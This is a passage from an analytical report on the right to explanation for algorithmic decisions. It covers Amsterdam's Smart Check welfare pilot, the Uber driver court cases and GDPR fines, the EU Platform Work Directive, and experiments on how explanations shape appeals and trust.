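The city tried the reweighted model on real applications between April and August 2023. Smart Check scored 1,582 of them and flagged 408, or 26 percent, according to *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering op basis van de AVG* (Çapkurt, 2025). Çapkurt is a legal scholar at Leiden and vice-chair of Amsterdam's Personal Data Commission, one of the bodies that approved the project. For each flagged application, staff answered a checklist of six questions, including whether the three data points that contributed most to the score clearly indicated a problem. This was a sensible use of an interpretable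 model, since staff could check the actual grounds for the flag.

Lighthouse Reports found that the model mostly increased the number of investigations and was barely better than the old process at picking the right cases. The bias had also reversed. The model now wrongly flagged women 22 percent more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than others.

The threshold was probably part of the problem. More than half of the training cases had needed investigating, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7 percent of people. If those were the true rates, and nothing else differed, someone just above the 0.56 threshold would have had only about a 9 percent chance of needing investigation. The city could have fixed this by raising the threshold. The reversed bias is harder to explain, and chance may have played a part. If half the applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged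 14 percent of them and 11.5 percent of the men, even an unbiased model would produce a gap that large more than one time in ten.

The city's account is more favourable. On its research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, it reports that the model appeared to outperform the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, partly because, according to Lighthouse Reports, the model had fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so there was nothing to compare it with over the same months. The journalists' account has the advantage of published figures, although the city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results when it ran the journalists' tests.

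In November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot because the city could not rule out discrimination with certainty. Çapkurt objects that nobody can rule out bias with certainty, and that the real issue is how much bias is acceptable. That is right, and it applies equally to the caseworkers who took over again. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, called the outcome "a decision to go back to the analog process". The city's own tests had found that process to be biased. In the City of Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, the alderman later told the city council about plans to add random checks to see whether bias affects enforcement.

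### The Participation Council says no

Long before the pilot, the team had taken the project to the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients, advocates and other representatives. In late 2021, the team gave the Council a detailed presentation on the algorithm's purpose, data, parameters and bias analysis, and answered questions. Two more meetings followed. In March 2022, the Council advised the city to stop the experiment, arguing that it interfered with people's fundamental rights.

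The Council gave three reasons. It considered the use of features such as year of birth discriminatory. It thought processing so much personal data was disproportionate when only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent. It also objected that the city was using algorithms on citizens' data without transparency or democratic control.

In response to the first reason, the city removed age and other features. Even that decision was contestable, because Algorithm Audit's panel, which included people with different expertise and interests, listed age as an acceptable criterion for re-examining welfare claims in Rotterdam. In response to the second reason, the city took more care to show that it used data responsibly, but it still went ahead with the project.

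The pilot's numbers make the dispute over proportionality more concrete. If three percent of the 1,582 applications were fraudulent, that is about 47. Even if Smart Check had caught all of them, nearly nine in ten of the 408 people it flagged would not have been fraudsters. The city would reply that it was also looking for honest mistakes, which can leave people in debt when they have to repay benefits. Its entry in the national algorithm register, Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, presents the system as a way to spare people both debts and unnecessary investigations. The two sides could have agreed on every number and still disagreed about whether the city should search applicants' data for mistakes to protect them.

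Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the Council would ever have approved, and attributed this to emotion and fear of another scandal. This seems unfair to the Council. Its members understood enough of the system to name a feature they thought discriminatory, and they had a consistent reason for rejecting the rest. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, agreed that the caseworkers discriminated too. She and other advocates wanted the city to focus instead on benefits that had not kept up with the cost of living, the paperwork required of recipients and officials' distrust of them. According to the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged*, a study of benefit recipients found that a hypothetical right of appeal raised their trust in welfare AI only slightly and did not change their fundamental rejection of it.

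More people might have accepted the model if it had a different purpose. El Aazani and colleagues report that the Algorithm Audit panel would allow more kinds of profiling if a re-examination were meant to help people get their claim right than if it started from suspicion. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to benefits but don't claim them. Such an algorithm could use the same type of model, with curves that are just as easy to read.

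### What the readable model added to the debate

The city considers the consultation a success. On its platform, it credits the Council with a crucial role, and the City of Amsterdam's *Guidelines for citizen participation on AI* cite the project as a good example. Under the same guidelines, officials should be clear from the start about what citizens' input can change. The consultation is harder to praise by that standard, because the Council's advice could change the list of features but could not stop the project. The members ended their involvement after about six months.

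The elected city council had even less influence. Its members learned of Smart Check only in March 2023, the month the pilot was due to start. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member, felt that they were "being informed" rather than asked. This supports the Participation Council's complaint about democratic control, which the city could not have resolved by charting how the model worked. Resolving it required public justification, as described in an earlier section, and a vote before the city had spent years on the work.

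The Council's useful criticism of the features did not depend on an interpretable model either. Its members needed only a list of inputs to object to year of birth, and the city could have provided one for a neural network too. The curves would have mattered in an argument about, for example, whether four addresses should count against someone twice as much as two. The recipients' representatives opposed scoring people at all, so they had no interest in negotiating such weights.

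The staff with their checklist and the journalists probably gained most from the choice of an EBM. The journalists could build a hypothetical applicant and see how the model scored her. Applicants gained less. The city told them about the algorithm on the application form and let them opt out, but nobody did, perhaps because refusing a fraud check looks suspicious. Çapkurt could not establish from the published documents whether the city told flagged applicants why the system had selected them. Under Dutch case law, authorities should be able to explain this. If the city didn't give applicants that explanation, the reason was not technical, because the model made it easy to produce.

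De Zwart and IJmker both thought that the city's careful procedures had drawn attention away from whether it should profile applicants at all. The city's response provides some evidence for this, since it removed features, reweighted data and tested again. It is less clear that the model's readability steered the debate towards technical questions, because most of that response came from bias tests and impact assessments, which the city would have carried out on an opaque model too. An interpretable model may have made officials more confident that they had dealt with the criticism. In its register entry, the city still promises fairer treatment and better selection than a staff member could achieve. The city last changed the entry in September 2025, but it does not include the pilot's outcome.

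The Participation Council no longer exists. The city's executive proposed abolishing it in December 2023, a few weeks after the alderman stopped the pilot, and the city council agreed in the City of Amsterdam's *Intrekking van de Verordening Participatieraad Amsterdam* (2024). The decision does not link the abolition to Smart Check. The City of Amsterdam's (2025) rules for a new Advisory Council exclude former members of the Participation Council, so the people who spent months learning how the model worked cannot advise on the next model as members of the new council.

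The city did what the Council had recommended, but for a different reason. De Koning had wanted about another year to refine the model. If the model had passed its bias tests in the pilot, the alderman's stated reason for stopping would no longer have applied, but the Council's objections to the purpose, the use of data and the lack of a democratic decision would have been just as strong.

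## Uber: one driver's explanation and drivers' collective claims

Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam, so drivers from Britain and Portugal went to court there after the company blocked them from its app. A blocked driver wants to know what Uber thinks she did. But the drivers and their supporters also wanted records from many drivers to find out how Uber sets pay and assigns work.

The App Drivers & Couriers Union (ADCU) and Worker Info Exchange, a campaign group that helps platform workers get their data, backed these lawsuits. A separate complaint from France led to one of the largest GDPR fines to date.

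### What the Amsterdam court ordered

Uber had told four drivers that it was closing their accounts for fraud and that the decision was final. Only one of the four messages described the alleged behaviour, according to *Uber judgment*, an account of the case by the law firm BDK Advokati. UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021) reports that the allegations in such cases included irregular trips and the use of software to manipulate the driver app.

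The drivers won little at first. Vice's *Landmark ruling forces Uber to share data with drivers in the Netherlands* reports that in 2021 the district court ordered Uber to share data behind two suspensions but did not accept that Uber had suspended anyone without human input. On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal overturned much of this in three judgments, two against Uber and one against Ola, another ride-hailing company.

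Uber said its software looked for fraud using dozens of rules, and two members of its risk team then made the decision. For three of the four drivers, the appeal judges did not believe the staff had made a real difference. Uber had not shown how the staff influenced the outcome or what qualifications they had, and there was no sign that anyone had contacted the drivers. The judges considered the review little more than "a purely symbolic act", as quoted in TaxiPoint's *Uber and Ola Cabs lose fresh data rights ruling*.

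The court accepted the human review in the fourth driver's case because Uber had interviewed him before closing his account. He therefore lost his claim to an explanation, which the court limited to decisions that a computer makes alone. *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), a Dutch case note, criticises this limit because an algorithm can be crucial to a decision that a person formally makes. This driver had at least heard the accusation, but another might lose the right after a short, uninformative interview.

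For automated decisions, the court required the companies to disclose the factors they considered and the weight of each "at an aggregate level". The information also had to be complete enough for drivers to understand the reasons for a decision. Suppose Uber told a driver that detours make up half of its fraud score, cancelled trips 30 percent and passenger complaints 20 percent. She would know which factors the system uses, but not which trip led to the decision. If she took a long route on 3 March because the police had closed a bridge, she would need Uber to tell her the date and route of the trip before she could explain the detour.

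The judgments also covered pay and the allocation of rides. The district court had held that allocating rides does not significantly affect drivers, according to BDK Advokati's *Dutch court clarifies the limits to the right of access*. The appeal judges disagreed and also found that pricing affects drivers considerably. One fare may change a driver's income by only a euro, but the system prices every trip. Ola had to explain its "fraud probability scores" and the earnings profiles it used to assign work.

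Both companies pleaded trade secrecy, and Uber added that an explanation would help people evade its fraud checks. The judges ruled that withholding everything was disproportionate and unnecessary, because the companies could disclose some of the information and still protect their secrets. The CJEU ruled similarly two years later in the Austrian credit score case. ICTRecht's *Data & Privacy Case Law Blog* (2026) reports that the Amsterdam court has since applied this principle to the social network X, which had restricted a user's account without telling him.

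Uber did not comply at first. In October 2023, the district court found that it owed two drivers 584,000 euros in penalties, plus 4,000 euros for each further day, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023). Uber had sent them more information about the human review, which the appeal court had already dismissed, but nothing about the automated part. ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply* quotes the judge's suspicion that Uber "does not want to give an insight into its business and revenue model".

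### The French complaint and the fine

In 2020, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights organisation, complained to the French data protection authority on behalf of 171 Uber drivers. The case went to the Dutch authority because Uber's European headquarters is in the Netherlands. As a result, the Dutch authority fined Uber 10 million euros in 2023 for failing to inform drivers and 290 million euros in 2024 for sending their data to the United States, according to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026).

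In August 2026, the Dutch authority announced a third fine in the case, of €824.99 million. It found that between 2018 and 2022, Uber's systems had temporarily deactivated drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently deactivated those whose ratings stayed low. No human had taken part in these decisions, and Uber had told drivers too little about them, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*.

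Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reports Uber's reply that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it had never automated permanent deactivations. Uber called the fine disproportionate, partly because only 126 drivers in Europe had lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. But that figure covers one year out of five and excludes temporary suspensions. The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions* notes that the authority has not published a total either, so outsiders can't tell how many people the practice harmed.

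By October 2026, Uber had stopped the violations and appealed, and no court had made a final decision. Uber says that its current policies include human review and let drivers dispute suspensions. Drivers get no compensation from the fine, and a driver whom Uber suspended in 2019 doesn't learn from it what she supposedly did. PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped the French drivers get their data, is preparing a claim for compensation.

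### Why drivers want to pool their data

Suppose Uber offers a driver 14 euros for a trip to the airport and truthfully explains that the amount reflects distance, time and demand. If it offers another driver 16 euros for the same trip, neither driver can discover the difference from her own explanation. The customers in the Apple Card dispute, by contrast, had spouses to compare themselves with.

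A driver's own history is hard to interpret too. If she earned 20 euros an hour last year and 18 this year, a new pay algorithm may be responsible, but she may also have worked quieter hours or faced more competition. Telling these causes apart requires comparing many drivers who worked in the same city at the same time. Likewise, one driver's average of 4.5 stars can't show that passengers mark down drivers with foreign names, but ratings from a few thousand drivers might.

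Drivers therefore requested their data individually and planned to pool it in a data trust, a shared database managed on their behalf. Uber argued that this was an abuse of the right of access because the drivers wanted to strengthen their evidence and bargaining power. According to Computer Weekly's *Uber and Ola ordered to hand over more data to drivers*, the district court ruled in 2021 that people don't in principle have to justify such a request, and that "the mere fact that data about him is being processed is sufficient".

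The format of the data also matters. Uber had supplied some of it as PDF files, which the appeal court did not accept as structured and machine-readable, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*. A driver can easily read her own trips in a PDF, but an analyst combining hundreds of drivers' records needs something closer to a spreadsheet.

*Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) is the best example of what pooling drivers' data can reveal. It analysed 1.5 million trips by 258 British drivers before and after Uber introduced dynamic pricing. Pay fell, Uber's share of fares rose, and earnings became less predictable and more unequal. Individual explanations, however many drivers received them, would not have shown that Uber's share was rising. The drivers had volunteered their data, so they may not be typical, and a before-and-after comparison can't rule out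 every other cause.

Pooled data also support a collective claim that Worker Info Exchange launched in Amsterdam in September 2026. The claim alleges that Uber unlawfully automates decisions on pay and work, and it covers about 241,000 drivers in the EU and Britain, according to the Irish Examiner's *Uber drivers launch European class action over ‘soulless’ and ‘scary’ AI algorithm*. The economic consultancy Oxera used trip data that drivers had obtained through access requests to make a preliminary estimate of the losses. In the Dutch data, 48 percent of drivers earned less per hour than before, losing 7,508 euros a year on average. In the British data, 66.7 percent lost an average of 5,337 pounds, according to the published extract of the claim, WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*.

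The claimants commissioned these figures, and no court has tested them yet. If the figures are right, 52 percent of the Dutch drivers did not lose income, so drivers may not all want the same remedy.

Uber rejects the allegations and says it does not adjust the price of a trip based on a driver's behaviour or her history of accepting and refusing trips. Drivers point to a 2023 remark by its chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, about "targeting of different trips to different drivers" based on their preferences or behaviour. The two statements may be compatible, because Uber could offer everyone the same price for a trip and still choose who sees the well-paid trips. To find out what Uber does, someone would need records of the offers each driver received, including those she turned down.

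### What the Platform Work Directive adds

Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) write in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* that about 43 million people in the EU work through apps. The Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, gives these workers rights to information that don't depend on a lawsuit, and gives their representatives a separate right to information.

| Recipient | What the platform must provide | When |
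|---|---|---|
| Each worker | Concise written information on the automated systems that directly affect her | By her first working day, before relevant changes, and on request |
| Workers' representatives | Detailed information on all relevant systems | Before use, before relevant changes, and on request |
| National authorities | The same detailed information | On request |
| A worker whose account the platform restricts, suspends or closes | Written reasons | By the day the decision takes effect |
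| A worker who asks for a review | A precise and substantiated written reply | Within two weeks |

The information must cover the main parameters of an automated system, their relative importance and how a worker's behaviour influences decisions. A worker can ask for an explanation of other automated decisions, such as a low fare, and discuss it with a contact person. The explanation may be oral. If a decision has infringed her rights, the platform must correct it or, if that is impossible, compensate her.

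These rights also apply when software only supports a human decision, so the driver whom Uber interviewed would have been entitled to written reasons. The rights cover self-employed people as well as employees. The directive also requires a human to take any decision to restrict, suspend or close an account, which rules out even brief automatic suspensions like those the Dutch authority punished.

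The directive requires platforms to inform and consult employees' representatives before introducing automated systems or substantially changing them. The representatives can bring in an expert, and a platform with more than 250 workers in the country must pay the reasonable costs. They have no veto, so a platform could hear their objections and proceed anyway, as Amsterdam did with its Participation Council. Representatives of self-employed drivers can get information but have no equivalent right to consultation. Whether drivers have a say in a new pay algorithm may therefore depend on whether they count as employees. The directive makes that status easier to establish by presuming employment where the facts indicate that the platform directs and controls the work.

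The directive only partly provides for pooled data. Platforms must report average income to representatives and authorities, but if half the drivers gain two euros an hour and the other half lose two, the average stays the same. Platforms must also evaluate, at least every two years, how automated decisions affect working conditions and equal treatment. This could reveal more, and representatives take part and receive the results. The platform still does the analysis, though, so drivers who distrust it will want their own database. The directive makes this a little easier by letting workers take their data with them, including ratings, and requiring platforms to give them a private way to contact one another.

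Few drivers can use these rights yet. Only four of the 27 member states put the directive into national law by the deadline of 2 December 2026 (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*). They were Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia (Haász, 2026, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre*). Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had implemented parts of it. Elsewhere, drivers generally can't enforce the directive against a private company until their country passes a law implementing it. The directive gives no rights to British drivers, who brought most of the first cases.

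### Do explanations help fraudsters?

Uber's warning about fraud resembles the security objection to publishing BOSCO's code, but it concerns people who learn the rules and adapt to them. Whether they benefit from adapting depends on how difficult or expensive it is for them to change what the system measures.

Colombia is a clear case of disclosure doing harm. The government used a poverty score, calculated from household interviews, to decide who qualified for social programmes. Answers on a form are easy to change if nobody checks them. Adriana Camacho and Emily Conover (2011) found in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* that scores suddenly began to cluster just on the eligible side of the threshold at about the time local officials received the formula.

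In a field experiment in Kenya, Daniel Björkegren, Joshua Blumenstock and Samsun Knight paid people according to how they used their phones (*Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, 2020). They estimated how hard each behaviour was to change, then built a rule that took this into account. When people knew how the system decided, this rule worked better than an ordinary machine-learning rule. So a company that has to explain its system can also redesign it to rely less on signals that are easy to fake.

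Some of Uber's signals are probably easy to fake. If its software identifies a cheating program by its file name, the program's makers can rename it once they find out. Uber also has reason to hide exact thresholds. If the system flags trips more than 20 percent longer than the best route, a driver who knows this can add two kilometres to every ten-kilometre trip without being flagged.

But a driver who learns that Uber flagged her for driving 15 kilometres on a 10-kilometre route can avoid another flag mainly by taking shorter routes, which is what Uber wants. She can't alter the record of the trip afterwards, because the passenger's phone and the payment left records too. Ratings are also expensive to fake. If an app averages all of a driver's ratings, a driver with 500 ratings averaging 4.5 needs 125 five-star trips to reach 4.6, and friends who took those trips to raise her rating would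 have to pay for each one. Other facts, such as a police order closing a bridge, are beyond her control.

Secrecy also harms honest drivers. Suppose 100 of 10,000 drivers cheat, and the system flags 80 of them along with one percent of the honest drivers, or 99 people. Explanations that give all 99 a chance to clear their names are probably worthwhile if they let ten more cheats escape, but probably not if they let all 80 escape. A company that refuses to explain should therefore have to estimate how much fraud an explanation would cause. In the Amsterdam case, Uber did not argue that total refusal was necessary, according to BDK Advokati, and it had told one of the four drivers what he had supposedly done.

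A platform could usually tell the driver what it accuses her of, including the dates, trips and records, while withholding exact thresholds and the technical signs it uses to detect cheating software. But if she denies having such software on her phone, she can't see the evidence she most needs to dispute. A court or regulator could then examine that evidence confidentially, as the CJEU allows for trade secrets, and have an expert check whether the software was there.

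## Experiments on how explanations change appeals, trust and preferences

Uber drivers asked for explanations so they could contest the company's decisions, and in the Austrian credit score case the CJEU said the right to an explanation serves the same purpose. But an explanation can also persuade someone not to contest a decision. A driver who reads a courteous account of how the fraud checks work may conclude that Uber is probably right about her, even when it isn't. Researchers have studied such reactions mostly by asking volunteers to imagine or judge a refusal.

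### Fewer appeals against an explained ruling

Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 adults in the UK to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. Some read how the AI worked, others read how it had reached its recommendation, and the rest got no explanation. ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a press release of 10 November 2026, gives the average answers on seven-point scales. Confidence in the reliability of the process was 2.82 without an explanation and 4.22 with one, and emotional trust was 2.72 without and 3.60 with. Intention to appeal was 5.26 among people who got no explanation, 4.46 among those who read how the AI worked, and 4.33 among those who read how it had reached its recommendation.

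If the scale ran from 1 to 7, people given an explanation still leaned slightly towards appealing. The release doesn't report how much the answers varied, which matters for comparing the result with other studies. If the standard deviation were 1.5 points, for example, the fall would be a little over half a standard deviation, which is usually considered a medium-sized effect.

Marius Claudy, one of the researchers, thinks explanations help people feel that a court takes their concerns seriously. In the researchers' analysis, feeling respected accounted for 61 to 72 percent of the link between explanations and trust. The researchers think courts could use these results to make AI-assisted decisions seem more legitimate.

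That would be good news if the rulings were right, but nothing in the release indicates whether they were. The small difference between the two explanations' effects is worrying. A general account of how the AI works is the same whether the ruling against a litigant was right or wrong, so it can't help her tell which. Yet it lowered the intention to appeal by 0.80 points, almost as much as the 0.93 points for the more specific account. People may reasonably appeal less after learning that a system is usually reliable, but a litigant who knows that the court has the date of her contract wrong should give that very little weight.

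The same concern applies to the general description of a system's role that Article 86 of the EU's AI Act requires. Refused applicants who read one might be less likely to complain, even if their file contains a mistake.

### Whether the right people appeal

Suppose a bank refuses 1,000 applicants, 200 of them wrongly. Without an explanation, half of each group appeals. The bank then tries two explanations, which have these (invented) results:

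| | Appeals from 200 people wrongly refused | Appeals from 800 people rightly refused | All appeals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| List of reasons with the applicant's data | 160 | 240 | 400 |
| Polite description of the system | 40 | 360 | 400 |

Both explanations reduce appeals by a fifth. With the list of reasons, 60 more wronged applicants appeal, and 160 others decide against appeals that would have failed. With the polite description, 60 fewer wronged applicants appeal. A researcher who counts only total appeals would rate the two explanations equally.

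An experiment on appeals has to include both right and wrong decisions and report the appeal rate for each. In 2021, Jakob Schoeffer and Niklas Kuehl similarly argued that an effective explanation should make people see a system as fairer only if the system is fair.

Researchers also need to choose what counts as wrong, since Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish several senses. The easiest to test is probably an error in the data. Researchers could tell every participant that she has never missed a payment, then send half of them a refusal based on a file that lists a missed payment. They could compare a letter about income, a list of reasons, a copy of the file and a statement of the model's uncertainty. Huang and Grote consider such a statement useful for contesting a decision, even though it isn't really an explanation. Researchers should count informal complaints as well as formal appeals,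 because Freiesleben and colleagues expect people to settle most such disputes by negotiating with the decision-maker, without going to court.

Such designs are feasible. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), a parole experiment with people in the decision-maker's role, combined the AI's recommendation with whether the prisoner had actually reoffended. An older study by Jonathan Dodge and colleagues, *Explaining Models* (2019), came closer to the position of affected people. More than 160 online workers judged the fairness of predictions that someone would reoffend, some from a model the researchers had corrected for racial bias and some from an uncorrected one. What-if statements about race, such as that the prediction would have changed if the defendant had been white, were the most effective at exposing unfair treatment in individual cases. So an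 explanation can make people more critical when it contains the relevant fact. However, the study measured judgments of fairness, not appeals.

The lack of better evidence is part of a wider gap. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026), a review of research on AI in the justice system, concludes that evaluations mostly measure efficiency and task performance, and much less often measure whether people understand the process or whether it is fair and legitimate.

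### A refused loan, with and without an appeal

*Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Draws and colleagues, 2023) separated the effects of an explanation from those of human oversight and a right to appeal. The 267 participants read about Kim, who had applied online for a loan to buy a house or go on holiday. They all saw which ten pieces of information the bank had asked for, including income, date of birth and education, and learned that the bank had refused the loan.

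The researchers then varied three things:

- Some participants also read how much each piece of information had counted and what changes would have led to approval.
- Some read that an employee checked the decision when the algorithm's confidence was low.
- Some read that Kim could appeal, either by sending objections and new information to the same decision-maker or by asking a different person to decide afresh on the original information. The others read that Kim couldn't appeal.

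Explanations made people rate the information Kim received as much fairer, and accounted for 22 percent of the variation in those ratings that the other factors left unexplained. The right to appeal made people rate the procedure as fairer, and accounted for 14 percent of the equivalent variation in the procedure ratings. The two kinds of appeal had about the same effect. The researchers found no evidence that human oversight made a difference.

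People who rated the procedure one point higher rated the overall fairness of the process 0.87 points higher on average, compared with 0.27 points for a one-point higher rating of the information. This suggests that a bank might gain more goodwill from offering an appeal than from writing a better letter, although the researchers didn't compare the two directly.

The right to appeal improved ratings of the procedure by about the same amount with or without an explanation, although in theory an explanation should make an appeal more valuable by giving people grounds for a challenge. One plausible reason is that nobody had to write Kim's appeal. Without an explanation, someone drafting an appeal would soon notice that she didn't know what to dispute, but she might not notice this if she only read that an appeal exists.

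In a preliminary study, 58 people chose which of five kinds of explanation best supported a challenge. Explanations that combined the influence of each input with a counterfactual received 29 percent of their choices, and the counterfactual alone received 17 percent. This fits the argument that the bank's sentence about an income of 45,000 euros gives its applicant little to contest.

The bank refused Kim in every version, and the researchers did not vary whether the refusal was right, so the study can't show whether explanations help people recognise a bad decision. Participants also judged how the bank treated a stranger, and seeing a stranger refused probably hurts less than being refused yourself.

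Explanations don't always make people more accepting of automated decisions. In Yurrita and colleagues' summary, the earlier study *There Is Not Enough Information* (Schoeffer, Kuehl and Machowski, 2022) found that people felt better informed when they got more information, though a list of inputs alone made no difference to how fair they thought the information was. It also found that explanations of the outcome led people to question the procedure. An applicant who learns how much her education or date of birth counted, for example, may well ask why the bank considers it at all.

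Research on courts also suggests that people want to be heard. In two experiments reported in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia found that lay people thought proceedings before an AI judge less fair than the same proceedings before a human. Giving people a hearing and making the AI's decision easier to interpret reduced the gap. A hearing lets someone point out an error, such as a wrong date in the contract, even if nobody has explained the decision to her. Perceptions of fairness don't show whether an AI judge would take proper account of what she said.

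Yurrita (2023), in *Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision Making*, criticises studies that treat explanations as ends in themselves, and would assess explanations by how they relate to people's right to contest a decision. To support that right, explanations should also include the reasons for developing and deploying the system. They would then cover more than the single decision and be closer to public justification.

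*Beyond Explanation* (2026) treats a missing explanation as one of five ways a challenge can fail. People also need access to evidence, somewhere to take the complaint, clear standards for deciding it and an effective remedy. Laboratory studies usually leave out these obstacles. Participants who say they would appeal haven't had to find the right office, meet a deadline or pay a lawyer, so stated intentions probably overestimate the number of real appeals.

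### Empty and misleading explanations

A 1978 study by the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues helps to explain why an uninformative account might still calm people down. Someone asked people at a photocopier to let her go first. When she wanted to copy five pages, 60 percent agreed without a reason, and 94 percent agreed if she said she was in a rush. But 93 percent also agreed if she said "because I have to make copies", which is true of everyone in the queue. For twenty pages, the empty reason made no difference, with 24 percent agreeing whether or not she gave it, while 42 percent agreed if she said she was in a rush.

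Malin Eiband and colleagues tested the idea on software in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019). Thirty people used a prototype that recommended meals with a real explanation, an empty one or none. The empty explanations produced about as much trust as the real ones. With about ten people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a sizeable difference, and a bad recipe matters much less than a lost court case. Langer's result for the twenty-page request gives some reason to hope that people read more critically when more is at stake.

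The Dublin results cast some doubt on that hope. Although the imagined rulings were serious, the general account still worked almost as well as the specific one. People did learn something about the AI from the general account. But if explanations build trust mainly by making people feel respected, a well-written letter with no useful content might build about as much trust. The obvious next experiment would add a group that receives such a letter.

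A misleading explanation can do more harm than an empty one. In *"How do I fool you?"*, Himabindu Lakkaraju and Osbert Bastani (2020) built a bail decision model that relied on two forbidden features, race and gender. They produced explanations that predicted the model's decisions well but named other features correlated with race and gender. When people with legal expertise saw these instead of explanations that revealed the forbidden features, trust in the model was almost ten times as high.

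This is a laboratory version of the explanation hacking that Huang and Grote warn about. The invented bank could do something similar if it used nationality in its decisions but explained its refusals by years at an address. The participants assessed a model rather than a decision about themselves. But a defendant usually knows less about the law than they did and sees only her own case, so there is little reason to think she would be harder to mislead.

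The CJEU requires companies to explain the procedure they "actually applied", which rules out misleading explanations if someone can check them. It does less to prevent truthful explanations that merely reassure. A regulator could detect these by looking at how appeals turn out. Suppose a bank introduces a new explanation letter and appeals fall. If a larger share of the remaining appeals succeed, and the bank judges them as it did before, that would suggest that mostly hopeless cases have dropped out. If a smaller share succeed, the letter may be discouraging people with good cases.

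### Two citizens' juries on accuracy and explanation

The experiments so far concern people's reactions to an explanation. In February 2019, two citizens' juries in Manchester and Coventry considered whether people would give up accuracy to get an explanation. In a citizens' jury, ordinary people hear from experts, discuss a policy question and vote. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (Van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) reports that the 36 jurors were chosen from 451 applicants to resemble the population of England, and that each was paid £500 for five days.

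The jurors considered four uses of AI: diagnosing strokes, matching donated kidneys to patients, shortlisting job applicants, and predicting reoffending to help decide between rehabilitation and prosecution. For each, they chose between three systems:

- System A followed rules written by experts. It was less accurate than a human expert, but anyone could trace its reasoning from start to finish.
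- System B was a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees. It was as accurate as a human expert, and people could learn which factors mattered but not how.
- System C used deep learning. It was more accurate than a human expert but gave no explanation.

| | Explanation very or fairly important | Voted for A | Voted for B | Voted for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke | 10 | 0 | 5 | 31 |
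| Kidney transplants | 13 | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Recruitment | 24 | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 26 | 15 | 13 | 8 |

Before the juries, 23 of the 36 jurors were uncomfortable with fully automating more decisions as systems became more accurate, about the same share as in a national survey. In the medical cases, they saw that getting an explanation would mean accepting less accuracy. If system C diagnosed 95 of 100 patients correctly and system B 85, choosing B would mean ten more wrong diagnoses. Jurors also noted that doctors don't normally explain how they diagnosed a stroke.

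In recruitment and criminal justice, participants valued explanations because people could learn from them and do better next time, which this report calls recourse. They also expected explanations to help people find bias and challenge unfair decisions. Accuracy mattered less to them in recruitment, where they doubted that any job had a single best candidate.

The figures for kidney transplants show why it matters to make people choose between explanations and accuracy. Thirteen jurors thought an explanation at least fairly important, but only three voted for a system that gave one. At least ten wanted an explanation but not enough to accept lower accuracy. A survey that asked only whether explanations are important would have missed this. Van der Veer and colleagues cite a survey in which 88 percent of 170 physicians preferred explainable AI, without being asked to accept lower accuracy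 in return.

The vote on recruitment is the least reliable. The Manchester jurors split equally between the three systems, while 14 of the 18 in Coventry chose system B. Both juries had the same facilitators and heard the same presentations, so the difference must come from who the jurors were and how their discussions went.

The criminal justice vote is hard to interpret because each system combined several properties. Some jurors preferred system A because they expected more contact with officers, who could take remorse into account. Another juror wrote that "accuracy is less important because the data are so subjective anyway". That juror doubted that the promised accuracy was real, and so wasn't giving it up for an explanation. A fairer test of how much people value explanations would offer two systems with the same rules, data and human involvement that differ only in what the person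 learns.

The witnesses may have influenced the votes too. In the medical scenarios, jurors heard from a kidney patient waiting for a donor and someone who supports stroke survivors. In the others, they heard from recruitment staff and criminal justice experts, but not from the people who would most need an explanation, such as a rejected applicant or someone facing prosecution. The researchers acknowledge this difference.

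Even in the kidney scenario, jurors tended to think about the patient who gets the organ. One said, "When you win the lottery you just need to know that you won." But other patients miss out on each donated kidney. If the system passes someone over for the fifth time because her blood test is out of date, she needs to know why, and the explanation could save her life.

### What stated preferences can settle

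The juries contributed to the guidance on explaining AI decisions that the ICO and the Alan Turing Institute published in 2020. The ICO's interim report on the project acknowledges the organisations that ran the juries (ICO, 2019). Van der Veer and colleagues conclude that lawmakers should set rules for each field rather than give everyone a right to an explanation in all circumstances.

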